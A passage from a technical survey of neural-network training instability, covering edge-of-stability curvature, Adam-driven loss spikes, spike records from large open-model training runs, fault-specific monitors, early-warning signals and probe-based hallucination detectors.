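The spike itself moves the weights to the flatter part of the valley floor. Let r = w₁w₂ − 1 be the error and D = w₁² − w₂² the imbalance between the weights. Each step with step size η multiplies D by exactly 1 − η²r², and on the valley floor the curvature equals √(D² + 4). With very small steps, D would stay at its starting value of 2.4, and the weights would end where the curvature is 3.12, which is unstable at η = 0.95. The large errors during the spike instead bring D to about −0.2. If the step size is large enough, the weights diverge. Farid lists as an open question whether the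 spikes in large language-model runs arise this way.

### Fifty-six step sizes on a small transformer

To see how a transformer behaves near the limit, Farid trained one with a single block, two attention heads and a width of 32. It learned to predict sequences from a fixed random process. Each step used all the data, so any irregularity had to come from gradient descent. Farid tried 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4 and repeated the sweep with three random seeds.

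Training succeeded at 48 step sizes in each of the three sweeps. Across these 144 runs, the final sharpness had a median of 1.07 times 2/η and a maximum of 1.21 times 2/η. None of the runs came to rest. At the smallest step sizes, the loss alternated almost perfectly between values above and below its downward trend, and at larger ones it oscillated irregularly. No single threshold separated the step sizes that trained successfully from those that diverged. With one seed, training diverged at a step size of 1.68 but not at 2.47.

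Farid then examined 26 of the successful runs more closely. At every step checked, between two and six eigenvalues were above 2/η, and the sharpness exceeded that threshold by 5% to 14%. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever ηλ exceeded 2 would therefore have gone off in nearly every successful run.

The average curvature along the actual steps, by contrast, equalled 2/η to within 0.2%. This is the value expected if the weights jump back and forth between two points. The gradient g then reverses at each step, changing by −2g while the weights move by −ηg, so the average curvature along the step is 2/η. The runs were also close to neutral in the Lyapunov sense. The largest stretching over two steps was between 0.9998 and 1.019, an exponent of at most 0.01 per step.

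Sharpness is even harder to interpret in ordinary training, which uses random batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient then settles at 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss stays lower. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that the loss can oscillate for reasons unrelated to this limit, so oscillation is not a reliable sign of reaching it either.

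### How Adam causes its own spikes

Most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight:

m = β₁ · (previous m) + (1 − β₁) · g
v = β₂ · (previous v) + (1 − β₂) · g².

It then changes the weight by −η · m/√v, apart from small corrections. The average m smooths the gradient, and dividing by √v rescales it so that weights with small gradients still move.

Smoothing raises the stability limit. At the limit, the error changes sign at each step but keeps the same size, and putting this into the update rule gives a maximum curvature of (2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38/η for the usual β₁ = 0.9. With rescaling, the relevant curvature for a single weight is λ/√v rather than λ. This *preconditioned* curvature rises if v falls, even if the loss surface has not changed.

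*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that Adam's preconditioner can cause loss spikes even when the curvature is constant. The paper ran Adam on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss for any step size below 2, but Adam spiked at much smaller ones. As θ approached the minimum, its gradients shrank and v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, decayed. This raised the effective step size η/√v, where η is the learning rate, and the loss jumped when it reached about 38.

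Because v adapts slowly, it keeps decaying after the preconditioned curvature crosses the limit. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradients began to grow, but v kept falling until step 845, so the instability built up for 63 steps. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely and the loss only oscillated mildly. According to the formula for v, doubling v in a single step requires a gradient of 32 times √v if β₂ = 0.999, but only 4.6 times √v if β₂ = 0.95.

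Lowering the learning rate during training may not prevent instability. Bai and colleagues proved that, for this one-weight loss and without smoothing, a common type of learning-rate decay cannot keep Adam stable if β₂ is close enough to 1. Lowering β₂ reduced spikes in their larger experiments, and many recent language models already use 0.95 or less.

### Curvature along the gradient

Crossing the sharpness limit does not raise the loss immediately, because the unstable direction may at first contribute very little to the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the change in the loss over one step is approximately

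−η · |g|² + ½ · η² · gᵀHg,

where H is the Hessian. This is positive exactly when

λ_grad = gᵀHg / |g|²

exceeds 2/η. The *gradient-direction curvature* λ_grad is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient's squared length lies along each eigenvector, so it can never exceed the sharpness.

For example, suppose η = 0.1 and the loss has two directions, with curvatures of 30 and 1. The limit is 20, so the first direction is unstable. If that direction initially accounts for 1% of the gradient's squared length, λ_grad is 1.29, which is below the limit, so the loss falls. Each step doubles the size of the gradient in the unstable direction and shrinks it by 10% in the other. The loss falls for four steps and rises on the fifth, when λ_grad has reached 26.

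Bai and colleagues compared sharpness with the curvature along the gradient, λ_grad, in a two-layer network trained with Adam, using the preconditioned Hessian. The sharpness exceeded its limit 10 times, but the loss spiked only 7 times, each time when λ_grad was also above the limit. In another small network, the sharpness crossed its limit at step 179 and the loss spiked at step 184. Sharpness therefore gave an earlier warning but also false alarms. λ_grad was more accurate largely because it measures whether the next step will increase the loss, so it gives very little notice.

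They then trained an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems. Random batches made λ_grad too noisy to use directly, so they used its lowest value across the previous, current and next steps. This "sustained" measure matched all seven loss spikes in the run, but it cannot be a pure forecast because it needs the value from the next step. The test also covers only one run of one small model.

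Their largest experiment trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. Training had several spikes at β₂ = 0.999 and fewer at lower values, which supports the proposed cause. The evidence that λ_grad predicts spikes is much weaker, because they show λ_grad for only one, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. It exceeded the limit there, and gradients in some layers had shrunk beforehand, as the theory predicts.

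### A stability diagram for Adam

If slow adaptation causes the spikes, they should occur only with some combinations of β₁ and β₂. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped these combinations by training six small models, including three transformers and two image classifiers, over a grid of values. In each model, a fairly straight border separated the combinations that produced spikes from those that didn't, with 1 − β₂ roughly proportional to 1 − β₁ along it. Spikes occurred on the side where β₂ was closer to 1.

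A quadratic loss gives the wrong β₂ threshold for spikes in a small transformer. With β₁ = 0.9, the fit for the quadratic predicts spikes only if β₂ is above about 0.987, but the fitted threshold was about 0.73 in a one-layer transformer that learned division in modular arithmetic. A β₂ of 0.95 would therefore be safe according to the quadratic but not in that transformer.

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss when a model is almost certain of its answers. The loss is quadratic in an extremely narrow region around the minimum and rises much faster beyond it. In the division model, this region was only a few millionths wide, about the size of a typical Adam step. Beyond it, the excess loss grew as roughly the 10.9th power of distance from the minimum, so doubling the distance multiplied the excess loss by about 1,900, compared with 4 in the quadratic region.

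This is a problem for every measure based on the Hessian, because the Hessian describes the loss only near the current point, and a single step can move the model too far for that description to hold. The effect may be weaker in large language models, which train mostly on new text and can rarely predict the next token with such high confidence. Tang and colleagues did not test models of that size.

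### When weight decay sharpens the loss

Spikes can also come from *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. If normalisation follows a layer, it cancels any constant that multiplies the layer's weights, so scaling the weights changes the curvature but not the network's output. Halving the weights doubles the relative size of any fixed change to them, which quadruples the curvature.

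Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turn this into a limit on the length |u| of the layer's weight vector. If λ is the largest curvature within that layer, the product ρ = |u|² · λ stays the same when the weights shrink uniformly. Gradient descent becomes unstable when |u| falls below

c = √(ηρ/2).

With η = 0.1, a weight length of 2 and a curvature of 5, ρ is 20 and c is 1. When the weights shrink to length 1, the curvature rises to 20, which equals 2/η. The *weight-norm boundary* is therefore the old stability limit for one layer, written in terms of weight length. This form is useful because it identifies the layer responsible and shows how much further the weights can shrink.

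In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay caused spikes only when the networks had normalisation. To predict the spikes, Li and colleagues replaced λ with the curvature along the layer's gradient. After they filtered out brief crossings of the resulting boundary, long stretches below it coincided with spikes. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, only some blocks crossed the boundary.

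They also trained a 187-million-parameter transformer, but used it to test weight decay rather than the boundary. Spikes became more frequent as the decay coefficient rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Both nonzero values are strong settings, since 0.1 is common for such models. Exempting the feed-forward weights from decay reduced the spikes and lowered the loss.

### Disturbing a training run on purpose

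Another way to measure fragility is to disturb a run and compare it with an undisturbed one. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a tiny change to one of them. A change made early in training reliably caused the two runs to diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), an early change of size 10⁻⁷ was enough to produce a substantial *loss barrier*, a region of higher loss on the straight line between the two final sets of weights.

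These experiments show that training is sensitive to initial conditions, but not that it fails, since two runs can end at different parameter values and both produce good networks. A test of fragility has to measure whether the disturbed run recovers.

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, were being trained to control a simulated running robot. All three had performed comparably before the change, but PPO then collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 carried on. A training run that performs well can therefore still fail after a disturbance.

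In language models, agreement between gradients from different batches collapsed immediately after each disturbance, so it is a sign that damage has already occurred. A learned low-dimensional summary of many training signals moved away from its healthy values before performance dropped in runs that later collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues stress that they found this pattern retrospectively and did not forecast any failures. Their published comparison covers only three kinds of disturbance. One produced a larger deviation in the summary than the other two (8.4, compared with 3.2 and 3.6), but it also caused by far the most violent short-term instability, so the deviation may mainly reflect how severe the disturbance was.

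### Cost and scale

Curvature measures require extra computation during training. The usual tool is a *Hessian-vector product*, which multiplies the Hessian by a chosen direction without writing out the full matrix and takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes. The table gives the extra computation as a number of ordinary training steps, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass and that each check uses a full batch.

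| Measure | Cost of one check | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, from a random start | Up to hundreds of products | Usually about 10 million parameters |
| Sharpness, from the previous estimate | Five products, or about 7 steps | 3 billion parameters |
| Gradient-direction curvature | One product, or about 1.3 steps | 187 million parameters, one spike shown |
| Weight-norm boundary | At least one product per layer | ResNet-50 |
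| Critical sharpness | 5 to 6 forward passes, or about 2 steps | Saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Stability diagram | A grid of training runs | Six small models |
| Perturbation test | A second run from the disturbance onwards | Robot control and language models |

Checking only every hundredth step would reduce the overhead of the five-product method to about 7%, but could miss a short build-up.

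Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues developed that method in *Taming Curvature* (2026). It starts each estimate from the sharpest direction found at the previous step. They trained language models with 8, 16 and 32 layers at a peak learning rate of 0.008, twenty times a common setting. The 8-layer model trained smoothly. The two deeper models diverged, and their curvature surged while the learning rate was still rising. The surges coincided with the instability, but the experiment did not measure how much warning they would have given.

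Reusing the previous direction works only if that direction changes slowly. In a four-layer transformer, Ramasinghe and colleagues found that it usually turned by less than 6 degrees per step. Farid measured a median of 86 degrees at the edge of stability, where several eigenvalues were nearly equal and kept changing order. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes a clear gap between the two largest eigenvalues, so both measurements can be right. Farid warns that the method underestimates sharpness without this gap.

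Hessian-vector products are also awkward to use because the fast attention code for large models often does not support second derivatives. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by trying different step sizes along the optimizer's next update. It defines the *critical sharpness* as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size that would increase the loss. On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, this equals the curvature along the gradient direction.

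Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and found that it fell early in training and then kept rising. This is progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but it does not signal danger, because the learning rate was falling and the stability limit was rising too. They did not test whether the measure predicts spikes. In a small image classifier trained on all its data at every step, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped abruptly to the limit, while ordinary sharpness climbed gradually.

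## Records of large training runs: which signals give warning

Researchers have tested curvature thresholds mainly on small models. Teams that train large models mostly watch signals that take less compute to measure, above all the loss and the length of the gradient, called the *gradient norm*. *K2-Horizon* (2026) records in unusual detail how these signals behave. It describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six open language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

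### Counting loss spikes

The team needed a definition of a spike that works for runs with different amounts of noise. For each step, they take the median m of the loss over a window covering the latest 1% of the run. They also take the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance between the loss and that rolling median. The score is then

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 · MAD).

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations are Gaussian. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Medians are useful here because a few extreme losses hardly change them.

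When a run went wrong, the team resumed it from a checkpoint and discarded the steps after that checkpoint. The table counts spikes in the discarded steps separately. A rollback here means a return of more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The last column is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Final-run spikes per 100,000 steps |
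|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 37 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 40 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 30 |

Neither size nor data explains these differences. The 3.7B model had more than seven times as many spikes as the 36B model, although both were trained on the same batches in the same order at the same peak learning rate. The 36B model has a different architecture, a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

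The timing of spikes varies too. *K2-V2* (2025), the same team's account of an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, uses the same z-score and reports that the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. In the 32B model, the closest counterpart in the newer family, only 52% did. The team suspects that the difference comes from the learning rate, which fell throughout the K2-V2 run but stayed at its peak in all the newer models except the smallest. The smallest model had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training, which fits this explanation.

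Many loss spikes are harmless. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of them lasted four steps or fewer. In one spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued. In another, it rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The automatic monitor therefore restarts the run only after a long spike, in which the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and 1.2 at least once. Such a rule can't give early warning because it can only detect a failure that is already under way.

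Problems can also occur without showing up in the loss. At one checkpoint in a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's scores had dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and about 15 on GSM8K (school mathematics), without a loss spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

### The gradient norm before a spike

The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm gives warning of spikes by modelling the chance that one begins at each step of the 375B run, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had spiked lately. Over the ten steps before a spike, each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Between 11 and 100 steps before, the norm had no measurable effect. The team concludes that the norm gives little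 warning, because a rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

Even if those ten steps count as advance warning, most alarms would be false. In the first phase, a spike began at about one in 2,500 steps of the final run. A norm three standard deviations above average multiplies the odds by 1.9³, or about 6.9, which raises the chance of a spike beginning at a given step to about one in 370. If the norm stayed that high for ten steps, a spike would begin during them only about 3% of the time.

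A fixed threshold would have a further problem, because the gradient norm can drift even in a successful run. In the one that *K2-V2* reports, the norm drifted upwards until about halfway through training and then fell.

More elaborate analyses of the training curves also work mainly when failure is close. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* compared 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. The best language models told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.73 at a point 2% of the training budget before the failure. At 10% before, AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.67 across models. Two specialised forecasting methods did no better than chance.

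### A spike that kept coming back

One episode suggests that better warnings may exist. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the 375B model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the monitor resumed the run from step 199,500. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The run got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. It soon reached another bad stretch and restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback of another 500 steps got it through.

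If the replays used the same batches, the data alone did not cause the first spike, because the run that started further back trained on them without one. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since five of six attempts failed in the same place. The weights or the optimizer's running averages at step 199,500 must already have made a spike likely, some 40 steps before the loss rose. On average, the gradient norm gave no warning that far ahead, so a useful monitor would have to measure something else in the model's state.

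### Monitors matched to a known fault

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, design monitors by asking where a particular fault leaves a lasting trace. Their main example is FlashAttention, the standard fast code for attention, which can introduce biased rounding errors when its backward pass uses low precision. The code never writes out the full table of attention scores, so engineers can't simply watch for scores that grow too large.

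Biased errors add up faster than unbiased ones, which partly cancel. After n contributions, the bias has grown by a factor of n and the random part by only √n. If the bias in one contribution is 1% of the random part, the two are equal after 10,000 contributions, and after a million the bias is ten times the random part. In this fault, the bias always points in the same few directions, so recent weight changes should concentrate in those directions.

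The monitor tests for this in four steps:

1. Save the query and key weight matrices, W_q and W_k, at two times 500 steps apart.
2. Compute the product W_q · W_kᵀ for each time and subtract one from the other. Attention scores depend on the two matrices only through this product, and the subtraction removes everything that was there before.
3. Compute the singular values of the difference. For a single attention head, these come from a small matrix, which makes the calculation much cheaper.
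4. Summarise them by the effective rank, using the same formula that Fernando and Guitchounts applied to Jacobians. A falling value means that fewer directions dominate.

Huang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 1 billion. They compared a normal run with three runs in which they cut the precision of two quantities in attention's backward pass. The most severe cut kept no fraction bits, so 1.9, for example, became 1. The table shows how far the effective rank fell below the normal run's. It uses the first-order part of the difference, which leaves out the product of the two matrices' changes.

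| Fraction bits kept | Shortfall in effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 13% at step 15,000 | Rises from about step 19,000 |
| 1 | 26% at step 35,000 | Rises from about step 36,000 |
| 2 | 10% at step 35,000 | No rise reported |

In the most severe case, the signal came about 4,000 steps before the loss rose. At that point, the loss and gradient norm were still falling, and the model's accuracy on a common-sense test was still improving. The attention weights looked almost normal, and their effective rank was 97% of the baseline.

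The study gives no alarm threshold and no false-alarm rate. It measures every deviation against a healthy twin of the same run, which nobody training a very large model would have. Choosing a threshold would also be difficult, because a 13% shortfall preceded a failure by 4,000 steps in one run, while a 10% shortfall in another was followed by no reported failure. That second run might have failed later.

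The monitor may be more useful for diagnosis. At step 15,000 of the most severe run, the reading from a second monitor, designed for a different part of the model, differed from the baseline by less than 0.6%, so an engineer who saw both readings would know to look at attention first.

### When the weights change but the function does not

The second monitor tracks the *router*, the small component that chooses experts for each token. The router holds one vector per expert and scores each expert by taking the dot product of that vector with the token's vector x. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the token goes to the experts with the highest probabilities. Some teams track the cosine similarity between the expert vectors, on the theory that growing similarity means the experts are becoming redundant.

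Huang and colleagues show with a simple example why this can mislead. Adding the same vector a to every expert's vector can change the weights a lot without changing the router's choices, because it adds the same number, a · x, to every score for a token x, which doesn't change the softmax's output. Suppose two experts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. For the token (2, 1), the scores change from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10, but the probabilities stay at 73% and 27%.

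Their alternative is to compute, for each token, the entropy of the router's probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and average it over tokens. With 128 experts, H is ln 128, or 4.85, if all are equally likely, and 0 if one expert has all the probability. Two existing models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, have average expert similarities of 0 and 0.5, but in both the entropy is 94% of its maximum.

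Entropy measures what the router does, but it is not yet a warning signal either. In the experiments, higher learning rates made it fall earlier and further. Several runs trained with the usual penalty for using experts unevenly recovered, so an early fall does not necessarily mean trouble. The normal level also varies between models. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model, the entropy is only about half of its maximum, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is by design.

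### Identical set-ups, different outcomes

Each of these records covers one run, or a few, per setting. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. They mixed random tokens into clean text and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 steps.

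With clean text, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size. With 540 million parameters, none diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and all 20 did at 70%. Between those levels, the outcome depended on the seed. In one example from the study, two of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise diverged, although the runs differed only in their seeds. Depth made models more likely to diverge. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

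A predictor that uses only a run's settings therefore has to give all 20 runs the same score. When half of them diverge, an alarm based on that score either stops ten healthy runs or misses ten failures. The predictor can still estimate the probability of divergence. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this probability before training starts. They approximate the network's dynamics as linear and measure how many of the modes have eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude. Adjusting these eigenvalues during training reduced the divergence rate from 66.7% to 12.5% in a setting with a high learning rate and no normalisation.

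Such probabilities are hard to check, even with 20 seeds. If 10 of 20 runs diverge, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 27% to 73%. If none do, the interval is 0% to 17%. A very large run usually happens only once. If its operators roll it back after an alarm and it then succeeds, they can't tell whether it would have succeeded without the rollback.

A monitor can predict which of several identical runs will fail only if it measures something that differs between them. Zhang and colleagues examined the largest attention score at step 1,000, around the time of the earliest failures. With noisy data, settings where this score exceeded about 1,800 produced at least some divergent runs. With clean data and too high a learning rate, the limit was about 4,000. A single run can exceed the limit and remain stable, so these limits apply to settings rather than to individual runs. They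 are more useful for finding the cause of a divergence, because a run that diverges with a largest score between 1,800 and 4,000 probably has noisy data. Normalising the queries and keys prevented every divergence in the noisy-data experiments, even at 70% noise.

### Rounding errors in the output layer

*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) found that, in a collection of small programs, 96% of unstable runs failed during the first pass through the data, and a rule applied at that stage could have stopped 121 runs without a false alarm. Late failures waste far more computing. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied "time-bomb" spikes, in which the loss looks healthy for most of training and then rises permanently.

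They trace these spikes to the output layer, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss does not push the average logit up or down, but Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which makes the average drift. In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, for the same reason as the common vector in the router, but computers round numbers. Between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format that most training uses (BF16) can represent only even numbers. Logits of 301 and 300 both become 300, so two tokens whose relative probabilities should be 73% and 27% come out equal.

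Chen and colleagues measured this error by recomputing the logits in 32-bit arithmetic and taking the root-mean-square difference. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. They then varied the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models, using five seeds. Runs that also stored the layer's weights in 16 bits failed first, runs with the usual mixture of precisions failed later, and 32-bit runs remained stable.

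Because the runs differed only in precision, comparing them gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation within one run. The comparison also shows that logit size is the worse warning signal, since the logits grew in the stable 32-bit runs too and would have set off false alarms. But the study tested no alarm threshold, and it provoked the spikes with unusually high learning rates in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Three different remedies, including a penalty on large logits, kept the rounding error small and prevented the failures, so a fault that engineers understand this well may be easier to prevent than to predict.

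Chen and colleagues also found that skipping the batches that triggered brief spikes only postponed the next spike, which agrees with the replays in *K2-Horizon*. In both cases, the model was already fragile when the triggering data arrived.

### Do runs slow down before they fail?

Fault-specific monitors only help with faults that someone has thought of. Ecologists and climate scientists have a more general idea, called *critical slowing down*. As a system approaches the point where its current state becomes unstable, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) gives a short derivation for a repeated map. Near a fixed point, a small deviation follows

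next deviation = a · deviation + noise,

where a is the slope of the map. If the noise has variance σ², the deviation's long-run variance is σ²/(1 − a²). The recovery time is −1/ln a steps, the same formula as for the depth scale in untrained networks. The correlation between one step and the next, or *lag-1 autocorrelation*, equals a.

| Slope a | Variance, in units of σ² | Recovery time in steps |
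|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.5 |

*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) explains why rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the standard warning signs.

Training does not fit this picture well. For gradient descent, a is 1 − ηλ, which approaches −1 at the stability limit. The variance still rises, but the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other, so their autocorrelation falls towards −1. A detector that waits for autocorrelation to rise would miss the approach. More seriously, successful full-batch runs with a fixed step size spend much of their time near this limit, so the warning signs would appear even when no failure follows.

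The signs are also unreliable in other systems. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows that variance and autocorrelation fall before a transition if the basin of attraction becomes narrower and steeper. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the usual signs can be weak or absent when a system changes state without any eigenvalue crossing the stability limit. Such a change might occur when an unusual batch knocks a training run out of a stable state.

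Nobody seems to have tested rising variance or slower recovery as a warning signal on the records of a large training run. In the closest experiment, a small one, *Feature Lottery* (2026) tracked a measure of how close an image model was to a bifurcation, a point where the number or stability of a system's states changes. After training switched to very small batches, the measure differed clearly from its value in an undisturbed run within 25 batches, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. The early change here predicted an improvement in the model's representations, so the measure detected a change but did not show whether it was dangerous.

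A test on large runs is now possible because the K2 Team has published its training logs. The logs contain 977 spikes in the final runs alone, along with long healthy stretches that could be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

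## Detection tests: false statements, damaged models and unfamiliar inputs

Monitors for a finished model are easier to test than monitors for training, because researchers can collect thousands of labelled responses from a finished model but can rarely repeat a large training run. Several groups have tested dynamical measures as detectors of false answers, damaged weights, repetition and unfamiliar inputs. Most compared their measure with a simpler alternative, but few reported a false-alarm rate.

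### Lyapunov Probes and false answers

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, propose that a language model's internal states fall into three regions. In one, the model gives the correct answer, and small disturbances don't change it. In another, the model reliably responds that it doesn't know. *Hallucinations* (plausible but false statements) should then occur mainly in the unstable region between these two.

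Their probe receives hidden states h from an early, a middle and a late layer, along with a number δ that measures how strongly those states have been disturbed. Its output V(h, δ) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that the model can answer correctly. For training, Luan and colleagues disturb the text by swapping words, inserting random tokens or rearranging the sentence, and disturb the hidden states directly by adding Gaussian noise. Both kinds of disturbance grow in steps, and

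δ = 1 − cosine similarity between the original and the disturbed state.

In the first training stage, the probe learns from undisturbed states, each labelled by whether the model can answer the question. The second stage adds a penalty with gradually increasing weight,

average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ),

which is positive wherever the probe's confidence rises with δ. The probe therefore learns to become less confident as the disturbance grows.

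Luan and colleagues tested the probe on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Their score is the AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are correct) against detection rate. Unlike the AUROC, its chance level is the share of positive cases rather than one half. The ablations on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, show where the gains come from:

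| AUPRC on TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability (no labels) | 63.8 | 70.7 | 49.8 | 40.0 |
| Standard probe | 76.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 |
| Lyapunov Probe without the stability penalty | 78.1 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 62.5 |
| Lyapunov Probe without disturbed training data | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| Full Lyapunov Probe | 83.1 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 65.5 |

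A standard probe, which also needs labels and access to hidden states, scores 8 to 25 points higher than token probabilities. The stability penalty adds 3 to 5 points, and reading several layers instead of one adds 2 to 6.

TriviaQA is also a favourable case. Across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the full probe beats the standard one by an average of 2.3 points, although the paper's text gives 6.2%. In nine of the 16, the gain is below one point, and in one of those the standard probe is slightly better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, every method scores about 25 for Falcon. If Falcon's answers were random picks from four options, a random ranking would score the same, so none of the methods seems to detect anything there. For two models that also take images as input, the gains over a standard probe range from 0.6 to 6.2 points.

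The method doesn't measure a Lyapunov exponent, because it computes no Jacobian of the language model and doesn't follow a disturbance from layer to layer. V also isn't a Lyapunov function in the usual sense of a quantity that falls at every step as a system moves towards a fixed point, since the penalty contains no term for how the language model changes its state.

Because the probe receives δ as an input, it can satisfy the penalty without learning anything about stability. Consider the probe

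V = σ(w · h + b − k · δ), with k > 0.

The probe's confidence falls with δ for every state, true or false, and at δ = 0 the probe is an ordinary linear one. If w · h + b and k are both 1.39, V falls from 0.80 to 0.50 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Luan and colleagues report exactly this average decline for Qwen3 4B. Such curves show only that the penalty worked, although Luan and colleagues take them as confirmation that their probes capture stability. In the ablations, removing the disturbed training data changed the score by less than one point in three of the four models, which also counts against the stability account. The penalty may help simply as regularisation, a constraint that stops a classifier from fitting noise.

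One could test the original idea by comparing how much small disturbances grow when a model answers correctly and when it hallucinates. The outcome isn't obvious, because false answers can also be hard to correct, as some were in Akarlar's experiments.

When trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other datasets, the probes scored 5 to 21 points lower than probes trained on those datasets, but they still beat all the methods that need no labels. Luan and colleagues did not run this test on standard probes, so it is unclear whether the stability penalty improves transfer.

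Other detectors measure movement through the layers. *ICR Probe* (2025) scores how much attention and the feed-forward network each contribute to the update at every layer. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) adds up the cosine distances between the normalised states of successive layers, using learned weights. A probe that reads every layer already receives the information needed to calculate these distances, so a movement score can help only by making that information easier to learn from. *PoP* is therefore right to compare its score with a single state, the best single layer and the entropy of the model's output.

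### A composite index for reasoning, repetition and damage

Brain researchers distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia by measuring how brain activity varies over time. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, applied two of these measures to GPT-2-medium, a 24-layer model with 345 million parameters. They recorded 128 randomly chosen coordinates, 32 from each of four layers, while the model generated 256 tokens.

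One measure is the *Hurst exponent* H, which describes how long fluctuations persist. For each coordinate, Ugail and Howard compute a running total of the deviations from its mean, cut this curve into windows of s tokens and measure how far it strays from a straight line in each window. This distance grows roughly as s^H. Uncorrelated noise gives H = 0.5, and a larger H means that high values tend to follow high values. They then convert H into a score that peaks at H = 0.7, which is typical of people who are awake.

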